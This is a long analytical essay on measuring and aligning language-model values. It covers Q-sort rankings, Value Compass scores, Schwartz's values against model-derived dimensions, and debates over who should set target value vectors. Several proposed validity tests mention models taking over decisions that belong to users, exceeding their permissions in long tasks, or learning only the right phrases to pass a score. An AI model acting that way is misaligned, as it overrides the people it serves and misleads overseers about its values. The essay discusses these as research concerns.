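Rating scales let a respondent call everything important. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren et al., 2026) avoids this with a Q-sort, a task in which people sort statements by priority into columns that each have a fixed number of places. This version has 140 moral statements and nine columns, from −4 to +4. The top and bottom columns hold only eight statements each, so a respondent who moves a statement into a full column has to move another out.

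Thirty-five people from 22 countries ranked a set of statements, and their rankings revealed three shared viewpoints: Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Twelve models then ranked the same statements ten times at each of two randomness settings, for 240 rankings in all.

The simplest test compares a model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it most resembles. Across the 24 combinations of model and setting, the median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332, so by this measure models hardly shared any of the three human viewpoints. In Value Portrait, by contrast, models' priorities looked fairly human. The task may explain some of the difference, because people moved statements around on a screen, while models had to write out all 140 in order in a single reply.

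Zheng and colleagues give more weight to comparing structure, which means checking whether pairs of statements that are close together for people are also close together for a model. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest correlation, at 0.176. But the human structure comes from differences between people, while the model's structure comes from differences between repeated runs of one model, so a low match is weak evidence that a model organises its values differently from people. Rozen and colleagues had encountered the same problem with questionnaires.

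The stability results are more useful. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave exactly the same ranking every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly did, yet Gemini's structural match with people was −0.033 at the lower randomness setting. A model that followed a fixed rule, such as putting statements near the top because they came first in the prompt, would also be perfectly stable, so repeatable answers are necessary for a measurement but can't show what it measures.

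### How much does the wording matter?

GPT-5.1 was the least stable model in the Q-sort study. With identical instructions, its rankings correlated at about 0.48 from one run to the next. Zheng and colleagues then paraphrased its instructions and averaged three runs for each version. The correlation between versions was 0.099 at the lower randomness setting and 0.302 at the higher one. Averages should correlate more strongly than single runs, so the change of wording must have caused much of the drop.

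Figures this low limit what the ranking could predict. In standard test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If we take the correlation between two wordings as the reliability, the highest possible correlations are about 0.31 and 0.55, even with a perfect record of GPT-5.1's behaviour. This was a small check on one model, and a shorter task might give steadier results. But the model is recent, and researchers had designed the instructions with care.

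Because a model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt, most studies average over several wordings. Han and colleagues use six prompts, three of which reverse the order of the options, and Shen and colleagues use eight. Zhang and colleagues use 625 situations and argue that variation is part of a model's values. This defence is reasonable, since psychologists measure a person's average happiness even though mood changes from day to day. But the average depends on which prompts are included, and there is no obvious population of prompts to sample from. Situations in which people use the model would be a better choice than situations invented to put pressure on it.

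Supporters can also point to a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Serapio-García and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence that models show reliable and valid personality structures under suitable prompts. But if scores are valid only when a prompt sets up a persona, they may describe that persona well and the unprompted model poorly. Han and colleagues add that well-known questionnaires are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce typical answers from it.

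### Scoring what models write

Another option is to infer a model's values from its answers to open-ended questions instead of asking the model about itself. *Value Compass Benchmarks* does this with CLAVE, the two-part value evaluator, which identifies the values in each answer. The online platform launched with 33 models and 27 scores for each. Ten of the scores are for Schwartz's values, and the rest cover five moral foundations, six traits from a value system built for language models, and six areas of safety.

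One study argues that questionnaires test whether a model knows the approved answer, not whether it follows the value in practice. It tested Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the five moral foundations. Both models scored very high on moral judgement questions and questionnaires, but much lower when they had to write answers.

This fits the developers' argument, but harder questions would also have lowered the scores. The open-ended questions come from a generator that searches for ones that expose differences between models. It looks for questions that maximise

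(1 − α)D + αI

where D measures how much the models' value profiles differ on a question, I measures how strongly their answers reveal values, and α sets the balance. As developers release new models, the generator can write new questions, so old ones that have leaked into training data matter less. On a fixed set of questions, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly identical scores, and on the generated ones they clearly differed.

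Choosing questions on which models disagree makes the models easier to rank but harder to place in the value space. Suppose two models give equivalent answers to 95 of 100 ordinary questions. A test built from the other five would make them look far apart. The scores could still show correctly which model favours self-direction more, but not how far either is from a target vector, because both might be close to it in everyday use. Changing the questions over time also makes it difficult to check whether a model's position has changed.

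The developers support their claim that the scores reflect behaviour with a question about two styles of teaching. o3-mini, which scored higher on self-direction and stimulation, recommended learning through experience, while DeepSeek-R1, which scored higher on conformity, recommended standard lessons. One well-chosen example can't establish a correlation between scores and behaviour. In a study of the platform, 15 users found it informative and easy to use, but that doesn't show that its scores are right.

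The platform comes closest to what BaseAlign needs because it measures the text that users would read. A useful next step would be to score the same models with Value Compass and Value Portrait and check whether both rank them similarly on each value. If they didn't, developers would have to decide whether to align what Value Compass measures or what Value Portrait measures.

### What must a measurement pass before it becomes a goal?

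A survey can tolerate errors that would ruin a training target, because training would reward the errors too.

The measurement should give familiar results when people take it, since only then do we have a good idea of the right answer. Power should rank low in most countries, and a person's scores should agree with their answers to the PVQ. The mapping from the World Values Survey fails the first check.

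The measurement also has to be precise enough to distinguish between the targets that developers want to use. The British and French targets for BaseAlign differ by only about 0.09 per value. If a new wording or a different evaluator moves a model's profile by more than that, nobody can tell which of the two targets the model is closer to.

If the measurement can be trusted, a model's value scores should predict behaviour that wasn't used to calculate them. Researchers could test this by having models with high and low scores for power each manage a budget on behalf of several people, with no mention of values in the instructions. Judges who didn't know the scores would record how often each model made decisions that belonged to someone else. With enough models and tasks, any real link between the score and the behaviour should become visible.

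Developers would need to repeat that test after training on the score, in case the model has only learned to produce the right phrases. If the power score falls but the model takes over as many decisions as before, the score is not a useful training goal. BaseAlign's safety experiment included part of this check, but its experiments with national targets did not.

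## Are human value dimensions the right ones for language models?

Schwartz's values are better suited to stating what people want from a model than to describing how models differ. The alternatives are other theories of human values, dimensions that researchers derive from models' own output, and learned representations with unnamed axes. None has clearly outperformed Schwartz's values so far, but the dimensions derived from models suggest a gap in his ten values, which have no obvious place for logic and evidence.

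### The case for Schwartz's values

Yao and colleagues considered several theories and chose Schwartz's because it is broad and has been tested across cultures. Its ten values cover ambition, pleasure and novelty as well as morality, so they apply to questions about careers, holidays and crime.

Questionnaires for the human value dimensions also exist already. A developer can take a country's averages from the European Social Survey, and a user can complete the PVQ in one sitting. A new set of dimensions would need new questions, translations and fieldwork before anyone could compare a model's scores with a country's.

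People and models can also share one scale, which let *Do LLMs Have Values?* compare models with both countries and types of people. The doubts about that study's scoring show how hard it is to build a common scale, but the comparison would be impossible without shared dimensions.

### Do the values fit something that has no needs?

Schwartz derived his values from biological needs, coordination between people and the survival of groups. A language model has no body, and no group depends on it to survive. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Human Norms* that value systems made for people may therefore not apply to models. In their illustration, a model answers that sanctity does not matter to it and lists accuracy, objectivity and respect instead. Two of the researchers, Xiaoyuan Yi and Xing Xie, had also worked on BaseAlign.

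Biedma and colleagues also scored GPT-4, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B on several value systems. They found that hedonism, tradition, loyalty and sanctity had little relevance to the models, and attributed this to the models' lack of experience, culture and religion.

This is a good reason not to say that a model wants pleasure or fears for its safety, but it is a weaker objection to using the values to label answers. BaseAlign requires only those labels, and advice to take a long lunch supports the user's pleasure whether or not the model can enjoy anything.

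A low score on an axis doesn't justify removing it. A religious community that wants answers that respect its customs needs an axis for tradition precisely because current models' answers give tradition little weight. If dimensions were chosen to fit the values models already express, people could be left unable to ask for any others.

### What other human theories leave out

Moral Foundations Theory traces moral judgement to five innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Researchers have used it to explain moral and political divisions, and it suits questions where people disagree about right and wrong. But it leaves out non-moral goals, such as ambition, pleasure and curiosity. Advice on choosing between a creative job and a secure one might score zero on all five foundations, even though the decision depends heavily on the user's values.

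Social Value Orientation (SVO) measures how much a person cares about their own gains compared with someone else's. In *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used it to test whether a model can act on an assigned orientation. An altruistic model should put the other person first, a prosocial one should maximise the total for both, an individualistic one its own share, and a competitive one its lead.

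The model answers six questions, each with nine ways to allocate coins to itself and a stranger. Its orientation is the angle

θ = arctan((other − 50) / (self − 50))

where "self" and "other" are the average numbers of coins each receives. A perfectly prosocial model scores 45 degrees and an individualistic one 0. The target is thus a single angle, where BaseAlign has ten numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. GPT-4 came closest to its targets, followed by Claude. Most models did well on the prosocial target and worse on the competitive one, perhaps because safety training discourages selfish answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh later found a similar pattern with self-enhancement values.

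Every option has an exact payoff, so the test needs no judge to interpret the model's choice. That choice may still not reflect the assigned value. In one published example, a model playing an altruist would keep 85 coins under every option and could give the other person anything from 15 to 85. It misread which coins were its own and gave 50, explaining that it had given away 85 and kept 50.

The scoring would reward this mistake. A model's score is 60 minus the gap in degrees between its angle and the target, and the altruistic target is 57.15 degrees, the edge of the altruistic range. A model that always gives the other person as much as possible has an angle of 61.4 degrees and scores 55.8. If it makes the 50-coin mistake on one question, its angle falls to 57.0 degrees and its score rises to 59.9.

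SVO also omits tradition, security, freedom and any other value that isn't about dividing something between two parties. It is unclear what "self" means for a model, which has no use for coins. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lawyers need an individualistic orientation in which the "individual" is the client, but a lawyer who fights for a client seeks gains for the client rather than for herself. A developer would have to decide whether a chatbot's "self" is the model, its user or the company that runs it.

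Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions describe differences between societies, such as how readily people accept unequal power and how far they put the individual before the group. In Ye and colleagues' earlier test with 17 models, a survey based on his work (VSM) predicted safety scores better than Schwartz's values did. The dimensions are less useful for personal targets, because two neighbours with opposite priorities get the same country score. They can also miss values that vary little between countries but a lot within them.

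### One answer in two systems

The choice of value system affects what a label records about an answer. In Yao and colleagues' workplace example, a model praises a user for agreeing to his boss's demand that he work the weekend to catch up with the team. The table compares their labels with plausible Moral Foundations Theory labels invented for illustration.

| System | The answer supports | The answer opposes |
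|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values | Achievement | Self-direction, security |
| Moral foundations | Loyalty, authority | Care |

Both sets of labels record harm to the user. Schwartz's values also capture his ambition and his loss of freedom, for which Moral Foundations Theory has no category. The moral foundations capture his loyalty to the team and his deference to his boss. Schwartz's conformity might have covered the deference, but Yao and colleagues did not mark it, so part of the difference comes from the labelling rather than the theories.

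A developer who wanted more respect for authority would reward this answer, while one who wanted more self-direction would penalise it. Scoring the answer on SVO would first require turning it into a division of gains.

### Asking models to name their values

Biedma and colleagues' own method, ValueLex, starts from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that a group develops words for what matters to it. Psychologists have used this hypothesis to find the main dimensions of personality.

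The researchers created 525 "respondents" by varying the settings of more than 30 models, such as the randomness of their output. They used fifteen prompts to ask each respondent for the words that best described its values, then reduced the 43,884 words in the replies to 197 different value words. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why measurements vary together, grouped words that tended to appear in the same replies. The researchers then clustered the words by meaning and used GPT-4 to name the clusters.

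This gave three dimensions, each with two parts:

- Competence covers the model's own abilities and its usefulness to users, with words such as "accuracy" and "helpful".
- Character covers social warmth and ideals, with words such as "empathy" and "freedom".
- Integrity covers professional and ethical conduct, with words such as "confidentiality" and "justice".

*Value Compass Benchmarks* later adopted these dimensions as one of its value systems.

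The values on the list are much like the qualities a developer would want in a chatbot. Models that had only learned to predict text gave quite different words, including "family", "money" and "faith", and their dimensions resembled Schwartz's four higher-order groups. This fits the finding that the value circle is clearer inside models before instruction tuning. Biedma and colleagues write that the values of tuned models reflect explicit human expectations. ValueLex may therefore have recovered what developers trained models to say about themselves.

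The claim that these dimensions, unlike Schwartz's, do not conflict is also weak. A model can list both "accuracy" and "kindness" without difficulty, but the two conflict when a user asks for an honest opinion of a bad poem.

To score models on the new dimensions, Biedma and colleagues had them complete 50 sentences, such as "My greatest worry is". GPT-4 rated the completions, and its ratings agreed well with human ones. Tuned models scored high on competence, while untuned models scored close to neutral. But a neutral score can mean that the text had nothing to do with values. For example, one untuned model completed a sentence with a question about upgrading a computer's memory.

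### From value words to five factors

Ye and colleagues wanted to find models' values without asking about them directly. Their generative psycho-lexical approach has five steps.

1. They collected text that models had written, including replies to dangerous questions and to the requests for advice in *ValueBench* (2024), a set of questionnaires adapted for models. They also added ValueLex's words.
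2. One language model broke the text into short statements, such as "Desire to perform well on the next exam". Another named the values behind each statement, in this case personal growth, self-improvement and achievement. Together with ValueLex's words, this gave 1,183 different values.
3. They removed near-duplicates and kept the more common value of each pair, which left 123.
4. They combined 33 models with 21 prompts to make 693 test subjects. One prompt was the usual "You are a helpful assistant", and the other 20 asked for a person with a particular value. Each subject answered 123 requests for advice, and GPV, the group's earlier scoring method, measured all 123 values in the answers.
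5. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, then looked for groups of values that rose and fell together across the subjects. Ye and colleagues kept five factors and dropped values that did not clearly belong to any of them, which left 92.

The table shows the results, with reliability on the same scale as for the PVQ.

| Factor | Number of values | Examples | Reliability | Strongest correlation with a Schwartz value |
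|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 | Benevolence, 0.65 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 | Security, −0.78 |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism, order, prudence | 0.84 | Security, 0.62 |
| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, achievement | 0.76 | Achievement, 0.66 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 | Universalism, 0.47 |

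Much of this resembles Schwartz's theory of human values. Risk-taking is associated positively with self-direction and stimulation and negatively with security, conformity and tradition, which is roughly Schwartz's contrast between openness and conservation. The factors also form a rough circle, with risk-taking and rule-following on opposite sides.

Some of the resemblance may come from the prompts, since 20 of the 21 were based on Schwartz's values. Ye and colleagues reply that favouring a value does not change how values are related, but it can change how they correlate. If half the prompts asked for an adventurous person and half for an obedient one, adventure and obedience would be negatively correlated across the subjects, even if models did not otherwise link them. Repeating the analysis with instructions companies give their chatbots would show how far the factors depend on the prompts.

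Rationality looks like the most useful addition to Schwartz's values, because none of them correlates strongly with it. This shows only that Schwartz's values do not measure rationality well. Ye and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that models differ from people, but people also care about logic and evidence.

The new system also has a gap, since power correlates only weakly with its five factors (−0.35 at the strongest). A developer worried that a model favours power would therefore learn little from the model's profile.

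### Is the new system better than Schwartz's?

Ye and colleagues compared the two systems in three ways. They first used confirmatory factor analysis to test how well each explained the pattern of scores. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so neither system fits well. On another measure of fit, RMSEA, both versions of Schwartz's system did slightly better than the five factors.

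The design of the comparison also favoured the new five-factor system over Schwartz's, because Ye and colleagues kept the values that fit the five factors and then assigned those same values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. They tested the five factors on held-out data, which rules out simple overfitting but does not remove this advantage.

The second test was to predict which of two models was safer. Predictions using the five factors were right 87 ± 9 percent of the time, compared with 81 ± 15 percent for Schwartz's four groups and 74 ± 16 percent for his ten values. The ranges overlap a good deal, so the result is encouraging but not decisive.

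For the third test, they trained a model with BaseAlign in each value system. The five-factor version scored −1.26 for harmlessness and 2.16 for helpfulness, only slightly better than their version with Schwartz's values. The five-factor target was at the end of the scale on every axis, −1 for risk-taking and +1 for the rest. Training toward it amounts to maximising a sum of five rewards, so the result is little evidence of how well the method can reach a point inside the space.

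Ye and colleagues make a stronger case against ValueLex. They argue that direct questions encourage models to give approved answers, and that changing a model's randomness barely changes its values. They also object to grouping values by how often the words appear together. A model that has just listed "fairness" may be less likely to add "justice", so two nearly identical values may seldom appear in the same list.

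One of their tests is less convincing. They sorted ValueLex's words into Schwartz's categories and found that the correlations mostly contradicted his circle. But if models organise values differently from people, a correct method should also produce this result.

Both methods also rely heavily on prompts that researchers wrote or selected. Real conversations with a chatbot contain more than 3,000 distinct values, counting every consideration that seems to shape its answers to subjective questions. No one could set a target for each, so any usable system has to group them, and the grouping again depends on someone's judgement.

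### Learned representations without named values

Another option is to give up named axes. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose UniVaR, a neural representation of the values in models' output, and use it to compare 15 models in 25 languages. UniVaR turns answers to questions about values into long lists of numbers, and similar lists are meant to indicate similar values.

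A learned representation could preserve distinctions that scores on Schwartz's ten values would erase. For example, one answer might urge a daughter to care for her father herself, while another might urge her to pay for a good nurse. Schwartz's labels could be identical for the two answers because both support benevolence.

A learned representation might also separate two answers because one is longer or more formal. Cahyawijaya and colleagues address the right problem, reporting that UniVaR is less affected by writing style, common word choices and traces of translation. A reader can look at an answer and dispute its score for a named value such as benevolence, but has no basis for disputing a rise of 0.3 in the 200th number of a learned representation.

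Developers could still train toward a position in such a space, for example the average position of answers that a community had approved. The community could judge the results, but it could not interpret the target position or ask for slightly more emphasis on a value such as security. Kim and colleagues had the same problem with VALUEFLOW's embedding and went back to steering with named values.

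### How to choose

A good set of dimensions should cover the values that matter, give similar scores when measurements are repeated, predict behaviour, make sense to its users, and allow comparison with human respondents. The table lists ratings for each option based on the evidence so far.

| Option | Coverage | Reliability | Prediction of behaviour | Legibility | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
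| Schwartz's values | Broad, weak on logic and evidence | Mixed, neighbours blur | Little evidence | High | Strong, large surveys exist |
| Moral foundations | Moral concerns only | Scores depend on the type of test | Little evidence | High | Possible, questionnaires exist |
| SVO | Self against others | Exact choices, but models can misread them | Records choices in one game | High | Possible, people take the same test |
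| Hofstede's dimensions | Differences between societies | Unclear for models | Beat Schwartz's values in one small test | Moderate | Countries only |
| ValueLex | How models describe themselves | Weak evidence | Little evidence | High | No human baseline |
| Five factors | Broad, weak on power | Good within each factor | Best result on safety, but uncertain | Moderate | No human baseline |
| UniVaR | Potentially very broad | Designed to resist effects of style | Unclear | Low | Possible if people's answers are embedded |

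Ye and colleagues measured their factors with two different sets of prompts. Each model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average, though the correlation was only 0.19 for one version of Mistral 7B. The average may overstate how reliable the measurements are, because each profile has only five numbers. If most models score high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, even profiles from two different models will correlate strongly.

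Researchers can also check human value dimensions against people's answers, which they can't yet do for dimensions derived from models. Han and colleagues could test whether people who value tradition agree with the replies meant to express it. Nobody has comparable human scores for the five factors, although researchers could collect them with an ordinary questionnaire.

A value system used to set targets should above all be easy to understand and allow comparison with people, because people have to choose the target and know what they are choosing. That favours Schwartz's values, preferably with an extra axis for accuracy and reasoning. Prediction matters more for monitoring models, where a factor no one would think to ask for could be valuable if it warned of bad behaviour. A fair comparison would score a large group of new models on both systems, then test which scores better predicted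 actions that neither system's designers had used, such as whether a model exceeds its permissions during a long task.

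## Who sets the target, and can a vector express it?

Schwartz's theory describes which values people put first, but it doesn't treat any value as better than another, so somebody has to choose the target vector. Yao and colleagues suggest getting it from experts, national surveys or individual users, but each source has a serious drawback. A vector cannot express every goal, because rules, rights and facts are not amounts of a value. It is better suited to choosing among answers already judged acceptable than to making that judgment.

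### From what people value to what a model should do

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that Schwartz's values are descriptive. None is inherently good or bad, and people differ only in how they prioritise them. If a survey finds that French people put security slightly above self-direction, that is a reason to train a model to do the same only if we add a further premise, such as that a model should share its users' priorities.

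Gabriel argues that data about what people do or believe cannot settle what they ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and he thinks ours may be making similar errors. A target based on a survey of such a society would have preserved its mistakes.

Circumstances can also distort what people value. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to expect little. Hardship also makes people value security more, so a model trained to match a poor woman's profile might keep advising her against risks that could improve her life, such as leaving a bad job to retrain.

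Surveys are still useful evidence. Gabriel gives two practical reasons for aligning AI with a community's moral beliefs, even if there are no objective moral facts. Shared values help people cooperate, and in many cases they rule out malicious goals.

### Should experts choose?

Yao and colleagues suggest that a group such as sociologists could define values that promote responsible development and reduce social risks. Experts can consider harms that survey respondents have never had to think about and publish their reasons for each number in the target. BaseAlign's safety target comes closest to this approach, since the researchers chose it themselves.

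But experts disagree, even when they start from similar premises. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) derives five values from what human existence requires: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. Schwartz also started from the requirements of human life, but his ten values include pleasure and independence and leave out truth and education. The target therefore depends a lot on which experts a developer asks.

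Gabriel adds that even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not convince everyone else through evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree.

### Should a country's average decide?

A national target draws on thousands of ordinary people instead of a small group, and good advice about law or manners often depends on the country. But the average may not match any actual person. Suppose a village has five inhabitants, each scored from −1 to +1 on two values.

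| Villagers | Tradition | Self-direction | Distance from the average | Distance from the majority's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, Jonas and Kofi | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 each | 0 each |
| Lena and Omar | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.2 each | 2.0 each |
| Total for the village | | | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The average is +0.1 for tradition and −0.1 for self-direction. A model with this target would be almost neutral on both values, although nobody in the village is neutral on either. Copying the majority's profile gives a lower total distance than the average does, because it matches three people exactly and ignores the other two. If Lena asked whether to marry outside her religion, a model aligned with the majority would lean toward telling her not to.

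*Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar problem with pooled judgments in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. If most annotators don't notice that a remark demeans a particular group, a model trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. The researchers suggest giving the people most affected by a harm more weight, or in some cases a veto. Developers could weight an average this way, but they couldn't build a veto into it.

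Gabriel sees further limits to national targets. Some oppressive practices have wide support, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there. Decent people with different moral views also come into conflict, and separate national standards would not prevent this. AI, like the internet, may also be hard to divide into national versions.

### Should each user choose?

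Setting a separate target for each person avoids averaging. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that many requests for advice have no single correct answer, and that fitting a model to a group risks stereotyping its members. A model aligned to Lena's own profile would not give her the majority's advice.

The main objection is that advice affects other people. Suppose a manager who values power above everything asks how to deal with an employee who has complained about him. Advice that fits his profile might help him silence her. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A model could combine a user's priorities with such a limit, but the limit would have to come from outside the user's profile.

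People may also want an assistant whose priorities differ from their own. The PVQ measures what matters to respondents in their own lives. Someone who loves excitement may want a cautious accountant because she tends to overlook risks, and someone who values obedience may still want a doctor who questions his decisions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that annotators in preference training usually judge something narrower, such as whether a response is harmless or follows the instructions. These judgments are about what makes a good response, so they may be a better guide to what people want from an assistant than a survey of their personal values. Researchers could test this by giving people the PVQ and then having them choose between unlabelled responses to their own questions. If people who put stimulation first kept choosing cautious advice, their profiles would make poor targets.

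### Rules and rights are not amounts

Distance from a target vector can't represent a right, because it lets a gain on one value make up for a loss on another, while a right holds whatever the benefit of breaking it.

Suppose a hospital clerk asks a model to write to a patient's sister and reveal that the patient has an inherited disease. The sister might benefit from knowing, but the patient has not agreed to tell her. The table compares two possible answers with BaseAlign's safety target by adding up their differences from it on each value. The labels are invented but plausible, and the four values not shown are zero in every row.

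| | Achievement | Security | Conformity | Benevolence | Universalism | Self-direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Write the letter | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 5 |

Training would favour the letter because completing the task, protecting the sister's health and showing concern for her together outweigh breaking the rule and violating the patient's privacy.

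A heavier weight on conformity would reverse the result. With a weight above 9, an answer that upholds a rule would beat one that breaks it, whatever their scores on the other nine values. But conformity covers every kind of rule, so an office dress code would also override those nine values. The developer wants to protect one particular right, and no axis corresponds to it.

### Same vector, different judgments

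Two people with identical profiles can still disagree about a case. Suppose two nurses both put benevolence first, and a dying patient asks for help to end his life. One believes benevolence means helping him die, and the other believes it means relieving his pain and staying with him. Because they disagree about what benevolence requires, changing the numbers in their profiles would not resolve the disagreement.

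The same vector can also fit both a good answer and a bad one. If a user has burned his hand, one answer might tell him to hold it under cool running water, and another to put butter on it. Both express concern for him and his safety, so both could get +1 for benevolence and security, but only the first is good advice. An evaluator would have to know some medicine to tell which is correct, and none of Schwartz's ten values measures correctness.

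Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that applying terms like "helpful" requires reasoning. To judge whether an action helped someone, we have to work out what the person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. A score can record the result of that judgement, but not the reasoning needed for the next case.

They also argue that two options can be good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equal. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A vector improves on a single reward by keeping security and self-direction separate. But BaseAlign then adds the differences into one distance, so either one answer ranks above the other or the two tie.

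### Choosing principles by a fair procedure

Gabriel instead looks for a fair way to choose principles when people will continue to disagree about morality. One possibility is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. He considers human rights the most promising candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

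People can agree on the words for their values and mean different things by them. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents interpreted these principles differently, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Schwartz's finding that most cultures rank benevolence highly calls for the same caution, because people can agree that benevolence matters and still disagree, as the two nurses do, about what it requires.

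Another possibility is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society, as in the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" thought experiment. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. That last principle is about distributing benefits, so a higher universalism score would not capture it.

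People could also vote on the target. The result would have a legitimacy that a thought experiment lacks, because people have actually endorsed it. But economists have proved that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate at least one condition that seems mild and reasonable.

A fair procedure could also produce a value vector, for example if citizens debated the ten numbers and voted on them. Gabriel's argument therefore counts against taking the target from a research team or a survey average, but not against expressing it as a vector.

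### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards for its role, much as people expect certain things of a teacher or a driver whatever their own values. The people a system affects would negotiate these standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It respects the user's values, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. When the user must choose between options that are hard to compare, it helps them understand the choice without claiming to know which option is best. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test required the model to recommend one side of a value conflict, so a model could score well on personalisation by doing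 what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should avoid.

This approach is appealing because people who disagree about how to live can often agree about what a job requires. A priest and an atheist both want a pharmacist to hand over the right medicine. Agreement is harder when people dispute the role itself, as when parents disagree about what a tutor should teach about sex.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can sometimes use the norms people would hypothetically agree on. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can also run its own. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea of hypothetical agreement by proposing ways to approximate it when time or computing power is limited. But someone has to work out what everyone would accept, and if a language model does so, its training will influence the result.

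### Asking about values in context

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman) objects that single words such as "freedom" are too vague to guide a model. It defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. By this definition, "honesty" can cover several values, such as admitting how weak the evidence is, wording a message so that nobody misunderstands it, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

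In their method, a chatbot interviews people about a specific request and summarises what they would pay attention to in answering it. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in that context. These judgments form a "moral graph", which links values to ones people consider wiser.

One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants who might have said "tradition" or "authority" wanted the model to help her find people with more life experience. Others, who might have said "freedom", wanted it to encourage her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Tradition and self-direction conflict on Schwartz's circle, but a single answer could give her both kinds of help.

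Klingefjord and colleagues argue against averaging values because it loses the information about where each value applies and pulls the result toward the values of people who have not yet learned what others have. In their trial with 500 Americans, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated the women as experts.

About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. That is an impressive result for a trial with deliberately divisive questions. But people can like a process that produces poor guidance, and the chatbot's summaries may have made opposing views sound more agreeable than they were. Training a model on the graph was left for future work.

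### Written constitutions

Developers can also write their goals as text. In constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its answers using a written list of principles, and the results serve as training data. A later version let members of the public propose and vote on statements. Klingefjord and colleagues object that these statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", and that nothing determines which principle takes priority in a given case. *Justice After Identity* also raises the question of which principles a constitution should include.

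A written rule such as "Do not reveal a patient's diagnosis without consent" can protect the hospital patient directly. A vector cannot express such a rule, but it can specify how much weight to give security relative to self-direction when no rule applies. A list of principles often leaves that weighting open.

### How could a defender of vectors reply?

A defender could let fixed rules exclude some answers first and use the vector only to choose among the rest. From the set P of permitted answers to a prompt, the model would look for the answer r whose vector v(r) is closest to the target t. In the hospital example, the rule on consent would exclude the letter, and the model would use the vector to choose between a bare refusal and an offer to help the clerk ask the patient's permission. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention similar designs, in which some values must stay within set limits or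 always come first, so their criticism of a single reward is partly an argument for keeping several values separate.

Gabriel's discussion of "satisficing", or aiming for enough of something, suggests a second change. He gives the example of an AI that treats people with sufficient respect but not excessive deference. Since BaseAlign's distance also penalises answers that exceed the target, a developer who wanted only enough of each value could count just the shortfall:

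shortfall = Σᵢ max(0, tᵢ − vᵢ)

With a target of 0.5 for benevolence, an answer that scores 0.2 would lose 0.3, while answers that score 0.5 and 0.9 would lose nothing. For a value where too much is also bad, such as deference, the developer could add an upper limit.

Developers could also set a different target for each role, such as one for a tutor and another for a financial adviser. This would partly answer the objection about context, but somebody would have to justify each target, and two requests to the same tutor may still call for different priorities.

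The best argument for vectors may be that people can debate ten numbers more easily than a large graph of values or thousands of preference labels. Voters would need to see how each proposed target changes actual answers, since "benevolence 0.6" means little by itself. These arguments make a good case for vectors in ordinary advice, where several answers are acceptable, but they rely on rules from elsewhere to determine what is acceptable.

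### Misuse

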